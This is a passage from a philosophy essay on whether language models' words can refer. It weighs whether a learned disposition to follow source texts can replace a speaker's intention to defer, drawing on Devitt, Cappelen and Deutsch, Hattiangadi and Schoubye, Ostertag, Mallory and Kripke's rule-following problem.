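Rauti recognises that attributing a disposition to someone could be trivial if we were free to choose the circumstances. He answers that the speaker's deferential stance justifies the choice. Burge's patient has such a stance, since he would believe the doctor rather than a prankster. A model would have to show one too, for example by following the chemist when its prompt contained both accounts. Rauti's theory explains how a deferential stance could give a word its meaning, but it doesn't show that a model has the stance. It also doesn't cover proper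 names, which Rauti sets aside because expertise about them works differently.

### Devitt's five objections

Devitt thinks that Horwich's conditions require ordinary speakers to know far too much. One of his objections is that many people don't realise they are ignorant, so they won't defer when they should. He guesses that most users of most names are like this. A man who is certain that Einstein invented the atomic bomb may ignore a physicist who tells him otherwise, but he is still talking about Einstein. A finished model can likewise repeat a mistake after a user has corrected it, and this is no better reason to deny that the model's word refers than to deny that the man's does. The objection doesn't apply to training, which can correct a model without relying on it to detect its own ignorance.

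People sometimes refuse correction because they want to change what a word means. Pollock argues that people who adopt a broader concept of marriage, which Pollock treats as a new concept, to promote equality for same-sex couples should do so for moral reasons and stop deferring to other speakers about it. Developers could similarly train a model to keep using a new definition whatever users said. Its refusal would look much like the stubbornness of the man who is wrong about Einstein, but only the model would have departed from established usage.

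Devitt also objects that speakers would have to identify the experts. They can't look for people who know what the name means, because the theory is supposed to explain that meaning. Cappelen and Deutsch develop a similar problem. A leading authority on arthritis may speak only Mandarin and never have used the English word, and another may have learned English late and misunderstand the word. If the relevant experts are those who use "arthritis" correctly, their use can't also be what makes a use correct. In a passage that Pollock quotes, Burge identifies the most competent speakers as those who would persuade other competent speakers. Rauti adds that a deferential speaker need not be able to identify the experts herself, as long as anyone who thought about the matter could.

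A model doesn't have to identify experts during training, because the updates push it toward the usage of all its source texts together. But experts may be in the minority. Suppose nine out of ten sentences that call a tree an elm come from people who can't tell elms from beeches. Training will then fit the model mostly to their usage. Context can help, since a model predicts a botany paper best by using "elm" as botanists do, but it won't help when the model continues an ordinary conversation about a garden.

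How much this matters depends on the word. De Brabanter and Leclercq distinguish words like "arthritis", for which speakers defer to an expert definition, from words like "game", for which they defer to the practice of the whole community. For words like "water", speakers ultimately defer to the nature of the stuff itself, and scientists stand in for it. Training on ordinary text comes closest to the kind of deference speakers show with "game", because it follows general usage. With "elm", the model follows writers who would accept a botanist's correction. It learns their mistakes about elms, but not necessarily their readiness to be corrected.

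Another of Devitt's objections, that people often defer to non-experts, applies to models almost unchanged. Cappelen and Deutsch imagine people who consider religious gurus the authorities on arthritis but still use "arthritis" for arthritis. Similarly, a model may adopt the usage of a user who is confident but wrong. If a word had whatever meaning its speaker would accept as a correction, the meaning of "arthritis" in the model's output would change from one user to the next. It is better to say that the model has been misled about arthritis, as the gurus' followers have.

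The remaining two objections concern names of dead people. On Horwich's theory, the basic regularity for "Aristotle" is that people accept "This is Aristotle" when pointing at him. Nobody alive can do this, so there is nobody to defer to. The English novelist Kingsley Amis died more recently, and when Devitt wrote, some people who had once been able to point at him were still alive. But other speakers could not be disposed to bring their usage into line with these people's, because Amis was no longer there to point at.

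Devitt considers two ways to repair the theory. Horwich could say that the experts' regularity consists in accepting many sentences about the bearer, but this would bring back the kind of description theory that Kripke attacked. Or he could limit this claim to the names of people who have died, but then a name's meaning would change when its bearer died.

A model can learn equally well from dead writers, so the absence of living experts makes no difference to training. The objection about Amis becomes more general, because a model that handles only text can't point at anyone and so could not adopt the experts' regularity for any name, even a living person's. But a historian can't point at Aristotle either. Both cases count against using pointing as the standard, but not against a disposition to follow how writers use a name in sentences.

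### What the word means before the correction

Devitt thinks Horwich would face a deeper problem even if he could answer all five objections. Suppose Mary calls beeches "elms". A botanist's habits can't explain why she does this, so the explanation must lie in how she understands the word. On Horwich's view, a word's meaning is whatever explains the speaker's use of it, so Mary and the botanist mean different things by "elm". If she later accepts the botanist's correction, she changes what she means by the word. Her readiness to be corrected therefore explains how she could come to share the botanist's meaning, but not how she could share it before then.

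Horwich could reply that laypeople and experts do mean different things. Devitt rejects this because people constantly explain one another's behaviour by assuming that they mean the same thing. A botanist would use the same words to report Mary's belief that elms are deciduous trees and a colleague's, and such reports usually explain what people say and do. The reply would also imply that laypeople who are ignorant in different ways don't share meanings with each other.

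Rauti's theory offers a possible answer. Mary's word could have its standard meaning now because she already has the disposition to use "elm" correctly when a botanist is present, just as a glass is fragile even while it stands undamaged on a shelf. Devitt doubts that this works but leaves his reasons for another occasion. The comparison does show that a disposition can exist before anything triggers it. But Mary's readiness to be corrected doesn't explain why she is calling a beech an elm, any more than fragility explains why the glass is on the shelf. Anyone who accepts this answer has to give up the idea that a word's meaning explains each speaker's actual use of it.

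For language models, Devitt's charge counts against relying on future correction. If developers froze one of two identical copies of a model and set the other to keep learning from whatever botanists publish, both would produce the same sentences about elms until the next update. It would be strange if "elm" referred to elms in the learning copy's output but not in the frozen one's, merely because the learning copy was about to be corrected.

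Past correction does help explain how a model uses a word now, so Devitt's objection applies to readiness to change but not to covariation with the source texts. But this explanation is historical, and it is closer to Devitt's theory than to Horwich's. Devitt suggests that the best hope for a use theory is to let use determine what experts mean and let a causal theory of borrowing explain how everyone else comes to mean the same.

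### Borrowing as an ability with a history

On the causal theory that Devitt developed, partly with Kim Sterelny, speakers pass the ability to use a name for its bearer along a causal chain. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *historical causal theories* describes this as lending reference. The original naming is rarely the only link between a name and its bearer. Aristotle's contemporaries used his name in his presence many times, and each such use linked it to him again.

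Devitt thinks that borrowing a name takes more than causal contact with it. He calls borrowing "in some sense an intentional act", in which the hearer sets off whatever mental processing is appropriate for gaining or strengthening the ability to use the name. Later, she refers to the bearer whenever an ability with the right history produces her use of the name, without having to look back to the lender. Devitt therefore prefers the word "borrowing" to "deference", which suggests something a speaker does each time she uses the name.

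On this account, a finished model's fixed weights are no obstacle to reference, because a speaker's later reference doesn't depend on her readiness to accept correction. Koch relies on Devitt in requiring a positive intention only when a speaker learns a term. This leaves the question of whether pretraining could produce the kind of ability Devitt describes.

That depends partly on what processing is appropriate, and Devitt says little about this. Memorising the shapes of letters clearly isn't enough. A sign painter who does this with "Napoleon" can reproduce the name later, but he hasn't thereby learned to talk about anyone. Wheeler thinks that a model doesn't borrow names through training either, because training uses texts only as data about sequences of words. This seems right early in training. A model that has learned only that "leon" often follows "Napo" is in much the same position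 as the sign painter.

The same training can later produce a richer ability. The philosopher Scott Soames requires a speaker to realise that a name is used to say something about its bearer. Moldovan reads this as requiring her to treat the word as a name in what she says and does, but not to have the concept of a name. A model can do some of this. It can conclude from "Napoleon lost at Waterloo" that somebody lost at Waterloo, use "Bonaparte" for the same man, and distinguish him from his nephew Napoleon III. It would have gained this ability gradually, without borrowing the name at any single moment. Devitt's account can allow for this, since he says that hearing a name may strengthen an ability as well as create one.

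Devitt's requirement that borrowing be intentional is harder to meet. Developers start a training run intentionally, but the requirement applies to the borrower, which here is the model. If models have no intentions, pretraining can't be borrowing in his sense. But it isn't clear that people always meet this requirement. Suppose a woman is half asleep while the radio repeatedly mentions someone called Ingrid Holm. The next day she remembers the name and asks a colleague who Ingrid Holm is. She is plainly asking about the person on the radio, although she did nothing intentional to pick up the name.

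Devitt might say that the woman's listening was intentional in some weak sense. It seems more plausible that the ability she gained is what matters, and that people usually gain such abilities by listening to each other on purpose. If so, pretraining could produce what Devitt's theory needs, even though the theory as he states it excludes pretraining.

Moldovan would resist dropping the intention to defer. He is replying to Isidora Stojanovic and colleagues, who hold that most deference happens by default and that speakers usually neither notice nor intend it. Moldovan argues that deference must be intentional because it can fail. In one of his examples, a learner of English wrongly believes that "clorange" is the English word for a kind of orange soda. She tries to use an English word and fails, because there is no such word. Moldovan infers that speakers who succeed in deferring also intend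 to defer. The intention may be unconscious, as when someone picks up their keys on the way out.

The learner seems to be trying to speak English, but failure alone doesn't show that anyone was trying. A vaccination can fail to make a person immune even though the person's body wasn't trying to do anything. Moldovan's cases are therefore compatible with deference that is neither intended nor guaranteed to succeed.

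Another of Moldovan's examples also creates a problem for a learned disposition. A woman says she is a liberal about same-sex marriage. She has picked up the word from both Americans and Europeans, without realising that they use it differently in politics. He thinks her deference fails because she defers to "the community" when there is more than one. A model trained on American and European texts is in a similar position whenever nothing in the context favours one usage.

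### Alfred's refusal to defer

Cappelen and Deutsch think that speakers can share a word's reference without deferring to experts or to the community. They extend Kripke's argument that people can refer to Gödel without sharing any particular belief about him, and see no reason why speakers should have to share an attitude toward other speakers either. Someone may refuse to defer to medical experts because she thinks they serve an unjust society, and still use "arthritis" to refer to arthritis. Some words, such as "tall", have no experts at all. Cappelen was once on a flight with all the world's experts on quotation, and if the plane had crashed, everyone else could still have used "quotation" to refer to quotation.

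They also argue that philosophers have wrongly attributed the requirement of deference to Hilary Putnam and Burge, who they say didn't even talk about deference. This overstates the case for Burge. The 1979 paper they discuss doesn't use the word, but in the 1986 passage that Pollock quotes, Burge describes "patterns of deference" that lead back to the most competent speakers. But their argument doesn't depend on this history.

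Cappelen and Deutsch's anarchist, Alfred, has trained himself not to form Kripke's intention, but he still complains about his neighbour's baby, Alpha. One might reply that he defers in practice, whatever he says about himself. Cappelen and Deutsch answer that nobody has specified which behaviour amounts to deferring. If anyone did, Alfred would find out and refuse to behave that way, and they think he would still refer to Alpha. They conjecture that no set of behaviours is necessary or sufficient for reference, just as no set of beliefs is.

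If Cappelen and Deutsch are right, a language model doesn't need a substitute for the intention to defer, because people don't need the intention either. The model would still need suitable causal relations to other speakers. Following Timothy Williamson, they hold that such relations make many different uses part of a single practice, and they don't expect anyone to define the relations without mentioning reference or meaning. Doing without such a definition may be reasonable for people, whose membership of the practice isn't in doubt, but it gives little help in deciding whether a language model belongs to it.

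Schroeter and Schroeter (2016), in *Semantic deference versus semantic coordination*, also explain how meaning depends on a community by appealing to causal history instead of deference. But on their account, this history links particular elements of thought, so a model without thoughts could not be linked to other speakers in the required way, even though deference is unnecessary. Rejecting deference therefore doesn't by itself settle the matter in favour of models.

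Alfred may also have a disposition that he never chose. He calls the baby "Alpha" because his neighbour did, and if she had said "Beta", he would now be complaining about Beta. He can't avoid this while he keeps using the name he heard. If he picked a name by rolling dice, he would be introducing a name of his own. So even if Alfred avoids all the behaviour that philosophers call deference, his usage still covaries with his neighbour's.

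The following case counts against the view that deferring is being ready to accept correction. Suppose Alfred hears a stranger on a train say that Odette has sold the boat, and he repeats this at home. He knows nothing else about Odette, so he can't be relying on a description of her. The stranger's companion then says that Odette's brother sold the boat, and that her name is really Odile. Alfred ignores both corrections. He is still talking about the woman the stranger mentioned, and he is still wrong about her. If that is right, a model that ignores similar corrections may refer too.

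Cappelen and Deutsch would probably answer that covariation is just the causal connection they accepted from the start, described counterfactually, and not deference. This seems right about the moment when Alfred learns a name. They could add that calling the connection a disposition gives it no extra power to fix reference.

But Alfred's later use also has to remain connected with what he learned. Suppose nothing he does links his use of "Alpha" with his neighbour's. When she tells him that Alpha is staying with her grandmother, he doesn't expect a quiet night. When she asks whether Alpha woke him, he replies that he has never heard of her child. Either reaction alone is compatible with his referring to the baby. But if all his reactions were like this, he would seem to be using a name of his own that happened to sound like hers. Even if no single behaviour is necessary for reference, it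 doesn't follow that Alfred could refer to Alpha without any behaviour that links his use to hers.

A model could similarly ignore some corrections and still borrow a name, but its use of the name would have to stay connected in some way to other people's use. For example, if a user says that Cicero has been exiled and then asks where Cicero is, the model should take both sentences to be about the same man. This requires much less than being ready to accept every correction, and a model can do it without changing its weights.

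Alfred also causes trouble for the identity thesis. If he has got rid of the intention to defer but keeps the disposition to use names as he learned them, the disposition can't be the intention. Someone who holds the identity thesis must therefore deny that he has got rid of the intention. A functionalist could say that Alfred's training changed only how he describes himself, much as a man who claims to have no beliefs about traffic still looks both ways before crossing. On that view, Alfred meets Kripke's condition and isn't a counterexample to it. The substitution thesis doesn't depend on which description of Alfred is right, because it requires only that his use of "Alpha" follow his neighbour's.

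## The view that no learned disposition can replace the intention

Alfred says "Alpha" because his neighbour did, and that may be enough for him to refer to her baby. But Alfred also hears the baby at night, resents the noise and wants his friends to know about it. Sceptics about language models can say that the example works only because Alfred has a mind, and that a system with no attitudes of its own would refer to nothing, however closely its words depended on other people's.

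Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye defend such a view in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models have no such intentions, not even implicit ones. If both claims are true, "Aristotle" in a model's output refers to nobody. A defender of the substitution thesis has to reject the claim about words, and a defender of the identity thesis has to reject the claim about models.

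### The bat in the window

The argument about words starts from ambiguity. A woman called Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." English has one word "bat" for a flying mammal and another for a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that what Sita said depends on which word she intended.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye vary the story to test whether the situation or the audience determines this instead. Sita sees something in the window and takes it for an animal. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally takes her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her sentence was about an animal even though her listeners had no reason to understand it that way.

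Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow for an exception. Sita might overhear the sentence without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, and later report that someone said a bat was stuck in the window. Her word then means whatever the speaker's word meant, and she may not know what she has reported. This is deference, but they think people rarely use ambiguous words this way.

The argument challenges any learned tendency to follow English usage. English usage includes both words, so a general tendency to write as English speakers do doesn't settle which one a model is following in a particular sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make the same objection to the lightweight intention that Mandelkern and Linzen describe. An intention to conform to a community might settle that a speaker is using British English, in which a "boot" can be part of a car, but it wouldn't settle which kind of bat she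 means.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that a model's words have no meaning, even where the context seems to make the meaning obvious. If a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot answers that a bat can, they say there is no fact about what "bat" means in the answer. Readers take it to mean the animal because that reading makes the answer relevant and is likely to teach them something. When readers do this, they pretend that a competent English speaker produced the words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result ersatz meaning.

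This view seems to go too far. Suppose someone replaced "bat" with the old word "flittermouse" in every source text about the animal, left the cricket reports alone, and trained a second model. That model would answer the question about flying mammals with "a flittermouse". If someone changed the word only in the cricket reports, the answer would still be "a bat". The original answer therefore depends on the texts about animals and not on the cricket reports, however anyone reads it. This dependence settles which use of "bat" the model is following, even if a sceptic denies that it amounts to meaning.

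A model could even be in Sita's position. A user might paste in a warden's note about a trapped animal and ask for a one-line notice to the members of a cricket club. Suppose the model writes, "A bat is stuck in the pavilion window," and the members, who have lost a bat, assume that it has turned up. It would be natural to say that they have misunderstood the notice, because it would have mentioned an owl if the warden had written about one. Sita's case shows that the way a sentence comes about can determine what it is about, whatever its audience expects, but not that only an intention can do this.

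People sometimes utter a word they didn't intend to use. Stone and Stojnić discuss slips of the tongue, such as saying "bat" when one means to say "racket". A tennis player who makes this slip has used the word for the equipment rather than the word for the animal, although she intended to use neither. On Stone and Stojnić's account, an automatic process selects an entry from the speaker's mental lexicon, her internal store of words, and sometimes it selects the wrong one. They think the selected entry, together with its history, determines which word she has uttered. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the player still intended to speak English. No doubt she did, but by their own argument that intention isn't enough to determine which "bat" she used.

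Some sentences will remain unsettled, as with Green's "Aristotle", such as one that a model writes when a user asks for any sentence containing "bat". That would be a reason to call this sentence indeterminate, but not to call every sentence meaningless, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye also give a general argument. Any string of letters, even one that no English speaker would find ambiguous, has infinitely many possible interpretations. Something has to connect the string with the conventions of English, and they think only the attitudes of whoever produces it can do so.

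### Implicit intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye, like Mandelkern and Linzen, don't require speakers to think about the conventions they follow. They distinguish explicit attitudes, which consist of concepts and can be put into words, from implicit attitudes, which show in what a person does even if she can't express them.

On their account, Sita's implicit beliefs about what English words mean consist in having a system of concepts that correspond to the words. For "bat", she has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment. Her implicit intentions are connections from such representations to her behaviour. If a thought containing the animal concept leads her to say that a bat is stuck in the window, this connection is her intention to talk about an animal. She doesn't need any further thought about how to use the word.

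Deference requires just as little. In their version of the Peano example, Lucy knows of Peano only from an unreliable web page. She implicitly defers to the page's author because she acquired a concept of Peano by reading the page, can combine this concept with others, and is disposed to express the resulting thoughts using the name "Peano". If she later gave her aardvark the same name, she would need a second concept, which would explain why she uses the name for the animal.

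Apart from the requirement that Lucy have concepts, this comes close to describing a learned disposition. Lucy learned the name from someone else's use of it, and what she retained now leads her to produce it. A tracking disposition isn't enough by itself, since even a word-frequency model has one without having concepts. But a model might satisfy the account if its disposition worked through different internal states for different uses of a name, and if those states combined with others and explained what it wrote.

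Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that any model is like this, partly because tokens often aren't units of meaning and the token "bat" has the same vector in a zoology book and a cricket report. The vector is the same at the model's input, but later layers combine it with information about the surrounding words. Stone and Stojnić describe how training separates the representations of "racket", because some occurrences help to predict "tennis" and "serve" while others help to predict "din" and "banging". BERT's separate clusters for the senses of an ambiguous word suggest that this does happen. Stone and Stojnić also point out that listeners don't receive speech already divided into words, so "I want a racket" can sound just like "I want to rack it."

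Hattiangadi and Schoubye also point out that developers can train the same kind of network on protein sequences or brain scans. They infer that a language model cannot encode the information that its vectors stand for words. But whether a trained system encodes this depends on how it uses its signals. Human neurons transmit similar electrical signals in response to speech and to smells, and people can still tell the two apart.

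They add that if models had any implicit intentions, they would be to predict tokens, because that is what training rewards. This confuses what produced a disposition with what the disposition is for. A toddler may learn to say "thank you" because her parents smile when she does, but when she says it to a bus driver twenty years later, she needn't intend to make anyone smile. The history of training doesn't by itself establish that a model intends anything beyond predicting tokens, so a defender of the identity thesis still has to show that it does.

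Randomness is a more serious problem. A model usually chooses each token partly at random, and early choices affect later ones, so it may give contradictory answers to the same question. When Sita chooses between ways of giving directions, by contrast, all her options express what she believes. Such contradictions are good evidence that a model sometimes has no settled belief to express, but they are much weaker evidence about reference. If a model says once that Cicero died in 43 BC and another time that he died in 44 BC, the two answers contradict each other only if both are about Cicero.

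Suppose someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, and she answers that they can take the F train. Her beliefs about the neighbourhood and the university explain her answer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model has no memories about Jackson Heights, only stored information about which tokens tend to occur together. This is partly an empirical claim. If researchers found internal states that corresponded to Jackson Heights and its railway lines, and that explained the directions a model gave, the model would have much of what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call an implicit intention. They would then have to argue that those states were not about Jackson Heights.

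### The right class of uses

Defenders of models sometimes appeal to the history of words rather than to anything inside the model. Gary Ostertag argues in *Language Models and Externalism* (2025) that history alone can't fix reference. He is responding to an argument that Mandelkern and Linzen base partly on Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, called XYZ. Its inhabitants call the liquid "water", but their word refers to XYZ and ours to H2O, even at a time when nobody on either planet knows any chemistry. Mandelkern and Linzen attribute the difference to which liquid was involved in each word's history.

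Ostertag grants that history explains why "water" on Earth refers to H2O rather than XYZ, since XYZ had no part in that history. But it doesn't explain why the word refers to H2O rather than oxygen. Wherever people have come across H2O, they have also come across the oxygen in it, so any causal chain that connects "water" to H2O also connects it to oxygen. A good answer has to mention something true of H2O but not of oxygen.

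Ostertag considers whether deference to experts could supply it. Chemists may apply "water" only to pure samples of H2O, and they don't apply it to pure samples of oxygen. But chemists also ask for a glass of water, and drinking water isn't pure. So ordinary speakers would have to defer only to what chemists say in scientific work, and even there the use of the word varies. A chemist who wants more water for a warm bath will accept a normal mixture of isotopes, but one studying a reaction that depends on isotopes may not. Speakers have to defer to the "just right class of uses", and Ostertag doubts that anyone can explain how they do so without mentioning their beliefs or other attitudes.

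The puzzle about oxygen concerns how "water" came to refer to H2O in the first place, not how later speakers borrow that reference. A child who intends to use the word for whatever her parents use it for will refer to H2O only if her parents already do, and her intention doesn't itself distinguish H2O from oxygen. So the puzzle gives no reason to think that an intention is better than a learned disposition at passing on an existing reference.

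Borrowers do have to follow the right uses, though, and a disposition does this better than history alone because it responds to context. But as with "elm", the uses it follows may not be the ones that set the standard. If cooks defer to chemists about what counts as water, a model that writes a recipe follows the chemists only indirectly, through the cooks. This is enough if the model acquires the word's reference when it learns the word from the cooks, but sceptics deny that it does.

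Names that many people share raise a similar difficulty. Cappelen and Dever once proposed that a name in an AI system refers to the dominant causal source of the system's training information. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that millions of men share the name "Muhammad". Either the name has no dominant source in the training data, or the source is a famous boxer, in which case the name refers to the boxer even when a program tells another Muhammad his credit score. The objection also applies to Koch's suggestion that statistics could play the role of Evans's dominant source, but not to a disposition that can follow a nearer source, such as the customer's file. If the name in the file had been "Yusuf", the message would have used "Yusuf" too, whatever the training data contained.

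### Intentional repetition

A model might always follow the right use of a name and still have the wrong kind of connection to that use. Fintan Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, remarks that externalists, who hold that reference depends on facts outside a speaker's mind, seldom explain why a program trained on human text would be disconnected from the causal chains behind that text. He finds one possible explanation in David Kaplan's view that speakers continue a chain by intentionally repeating a word they have heard. Mallory accepts that something causal connects a chatbot's words with its corpus, but says that this connection is "not secured by intentional repetitions".

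Kaplan was right that repeating a word takes more than making a similar sound. A man with a heavy cold can say "Cicero" even if he mangles it, but a gust of wind that happens to sound just like the name hasn't said it. But a learned disposition also distinguishes these cases. If people had called the orator something else, the man and a language model would have used a different name, but the wind would still have made the same sound.

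People also seem able to repeat names without intending to. A woman talking in her sleep might say that Aunt Vera has the keys. She has surely said her aunt's name, and her family might ask Vera for the keys. Kaplan could answer that the woman learned the name intentionally while awake. But somebody half asleep by the radio can also learn the name "Ingrid Holm" unintentionally. These cases suggest that intentional repetition isn't what connects one use of a name to the next. They don't prove that a system without a mind could continue a chain, since both people have minds.

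Mallory concludes that the words of current chatbots are literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful. Users play a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a speaker, much as an audience may treat a banana as Brutus's dagger without caring what the farmer who grew it intended. He thinks people can gain knowledge from such a game. Anyone who denies that chatbots' words literally mean or refer to anything needs some explanation of this kind. Baggio and Murphy point out in *On the referential capacity of language models* that if "Peano" refers to nobody in a model's biography of him, the biography's mistakes are false only under readers' interpretations. They themselves think that people rather than words refer, and that models cannot form intentions to refer.

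Make-believe explains why readers treat the biography as being about Peano, but not why they can learn about him from it. They can because what the model writes under his name depends on what people have written about him. So Mallory needs the same dependence that defenders of the substitution thesis regard as borrowing, though he denies that it is borrowing. He also restricts his claim to the chatbots that existed when he wrote. He thinks it may be possible to build machines that meet the requirements for a causal chain once externalists say exactly what those requirements are.

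### If the same texts had meant something else

Hattiangadi and Schoubye end with a thought experiment that challenges this dependence. In it, the people who wrote a model's training texts spoke English*, a language with the same words and grammar as English but very different meanings. The texts are identical to the real ones, so training would produce the same weights and the model would give the same answers. The model therefore seems to be sensitive to patterns of words and not to what people mean by them.

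It may seem impossible that people who meant different things would write the same texts, but one can construct a case. Pair Cicero with Catiline, and pair everything else with itself. Let π(x) be the partner of x. In English*, each name refers to the partner of whatever it refers to in English, and each predicate applies to the partners of the things it applies to in English. "Cicero" therefore refers to Catiline, and "is an orator" applies to whoever has an orator as his partner. The sentence "Cicero is an orator" is true in English* if and only if

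π(Cicero) is in the set of all π(x) such that x is an orator.

This holds exactly when Cicero is an orator, which is also when the sentence is true in English. The same construction works for relations, such as who denounced whom, and for any other way of pairing things. Speakers of the two languages could write all the same true sentences while referring to different men.

Unlike the earlier twin test, which exchanges the names in a corpus and so changes the model's output, this case leaves the words unchanged. A match between the model's word patterns and those of its sources is therefore no evidence that its words refer to the same things as theirs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use this point against Lederman and Mahowald's appeal to intelligibility, objecting that the model is sensitive only to statistical properties that usually accompany intelligibility.

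But a human who borrows a name would be unchanged too. Suppose that the conspiracy theorist who tells Martha about Barack Obama speaks a version of English* in which "Barack Obama" refers to a dentist in Ohio. Martha hears the same sounds, has the same thoughts, and forms the same intention to refer to whoever he is referring to, yet she now refers to the dentist because he does. If a model were disqualified because it would have come out the same, Martha would be disqualified too. A deferential intention lets the source supply the reference, and a learned disposition could do the same.

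*Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) supports this reply with a version of Twin Earth in which two physically identical thinkers, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth, work only with language. The first refers to H2O when it uses "water", and the second refers to XYZ. If language models can refer at all, there is no obvious reason why their reference shouldn't depend on their surroundings in the same way. The example shows that identical systems can refer to different things, but it doesn't show that language models refer.

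On this reply, a model trained by speakers of English* would use "Cicero" for Catiline, as they do. Baggio and Murphy propose a more extreme variation, in which a model learns only from photographs of ant trails that accidentally spell out English sentences. They think it is obvious that nothing philosophically interesting about reference would follow, however fluent the model became. A defender of the substitution thesis can agree. The reference that a disposition passes on depends on its sources, and the ants meant nothing by their trails, so the model had no reference to borrow.

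Martha still differs from the model in some ways. A child who grew up among speakers of English* would usually turn out differently from an English-speaking child. If "rabbit" were their word for cats, they would say it while pointing at cats, and she would learn to look for a cat when she heard it. She would turn out the same only in how she responded to words for things she never came across. Martha borrows the name "Barack Obama" but has connected other words with her own experience, whereas a model trained only on text has to borrow its whole vocabulary. Training on captioned photographs would narrow the gap, because speakers of English* would put the same captions under different pictures.

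A sceptic could insist that nobody can borrow one word without having learned others from experience. This is a serious position, but it requires perception rather than an intention to defer. The sceptic also needs an argument that thinkers that deal only in language cannot borrow words, since they seem to do so without any such experience.

The other difference is in what Martha's intention is about. It succeeds only if her word refers to whoever the theorist's word refers to. Training succeeds if the model's words match the words in its texts, and the loss would be just as low if no reference had passed to the model. This is the sceptics' best point. It suggests that an intention could pass a reference from one speaker to the next because it aims at reference, while a tendency to match words would not pass it on.

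This point is less decisive than it looks. As the Madagascar case showed, an intention to preserve reference can fail, so something has to explain why Martha's succeeds. The obvious explanation is that she got the name from the theorist and still uses it as the name she got from him. A model could have the same kind of history and disposition. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also cannot easily insist on what the intention is about, since on their account Lucy defers to a web page's author without thinking about reference. A sceptic who pressed the point would have to require more of speakers than Hattiangadi and Schoubye do, and might end up denying that small children can borrow names.

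### Which thesis each objection threatens

The objections bear differently on the substitution thesis and the identity thesis.

| Objection | Substitution thesis | Identity thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Words have meaning only if their producer has suitable intentions | Contradicts it | Compatible with it |
| Speakers continue a chain only by intentional repetition | Contradicts it | Compatible with it |
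| Following usage in general doesn't select one use of a word | Refutes it unless context or a nearer source can select the use | The same |
| Models lack concepts, have only prediction as an aim, and choose words partly at random | No direct threat | Threatens it |
| The model would be the same if its sources had spoken English* | Refutes it only if the disposition must fix reference without help from history | Casts doubt on whether the disposition is about reference |

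Ostertag concludes that nothing in principle prevents models' words from referring if models can have intentions to refer, or if reference doesn't require deference to other people's usage. He doubts that either condition holds. The first would hold if the identity thesis were true, and the second if Cappelen and Deutsch's view were. The substitution thesis adds a third possibility, that borrowers must defer in some way but can do so without an intention. Ostertag's argument against relying on history alone doesn't rule this out, because a disposition is more than a history, as the example of the model with overwritten weights showed.

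## Whether a disposition can make a use of a word mistaken

Two well-known musicians share the name John Williams. One composed the music for *Star Wars*, and the other is a classical guitarist. Suppose a woman hears about the composer from her teacher, then sees the guitarist on television and tells her family that this is the John Williams her teacher admires. She has made a mistake, because she intended to use the name for the man her teacher was talking about but applied it to the guitarist.

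A language model might confuse the same two men and mention the guitarist's recordings whenever it writes about the composer. It would then be disposed to use the name this way. A learned disposition can replace the intention to defer only if something makes this use a mistake rather than just a different use of the name.

### Plus and quus

Kripke gave the best-known reasons for doubting that dispositions leave room for mistakes in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The book describes a sceptic, inspired by the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who asks what makes it true that someone means addition by "plus". Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. The sceptic suggests that she has always used "plus" for another function, called quus:

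x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

All her earlier answers fit quus as well as addition, and if she meant quus, she should now answer 5. The suggestion that she meant quus is absurd, but it is surprisingly hard to identify the fact about her that rules it out.

The obvious candidate is her disposition to answer with the sum. Kripke rejected it for three reasons, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out. One is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too large for anyone to take in, so her dispositions also fit a function that gives 5 for those numbers and otherwise agrees with addition. The same argument applies to names. Miller, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein and Kripke's Causal-Historical Picture of Reference*, discusses Colin McGinn's example of "Kripnam", who is Kripke until some future date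 and the philosopher Hilary Putnam afterwards. A language model can only process passages up to a certain length, so everything it is disposed to write fits the hypothesis that "John Williams" refers to the composer in passages up to that length and to the guitarist in longer ones.

People are also disposed to make errors. Following Kripke, we can imagine a man called Smith who always forgets to carry, and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If his dispositions determined what he meant, he would mean a function other than addition, for which 28 is the right answer. In the same way, if the model's regular use of "John Williams" determined whom the name stood for, the name would stand for a composer who also recorded "Cavatina". There is no such man, and the model could not be wrong about the real composer. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*,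 adds that it doesn't help to include dispositions to accept correction, since people sometimes accept miscorrection. A model might separate the two musicians when one user objects and merge them again when another insists they are the same man.

Kripke's remaining reason is that a disposition concerns what someone will do, whereas meaning concerns what she should do. A model may have a 70% chance of mentioning "Cavatina" in a biography of the composer, but it doesn't follow that the model should mention it. Philosophers disagree about whether meaning something by a word creates obligations. But hardly anyone denies that some applications of a word are correct and others incorrect, and that distinction is enough to raise the problem for the model.

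One could reply that only dispositions in good conditions count. Jared Warren, whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, looks at what a person would answer when she is clear-headed and nothing interferes with her thinking. For a model, good conditions might include time to reason and an encyclopedia to search. Miller objects that the conditions would have to guarantee that the woman means addition rather than one of infinitely many other functions, and that no description of them could guarantee this without mentioning meaning. A similar problem arises for the model, which may keep the two musicians apart when its input includes an encyclopedia but confuse them when it includes a muddled fan page. The encyclopedia is the better guide because it uses the name correctly, but correct use is what the theory was supposed to explain.

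### Whether intentions escape the argument

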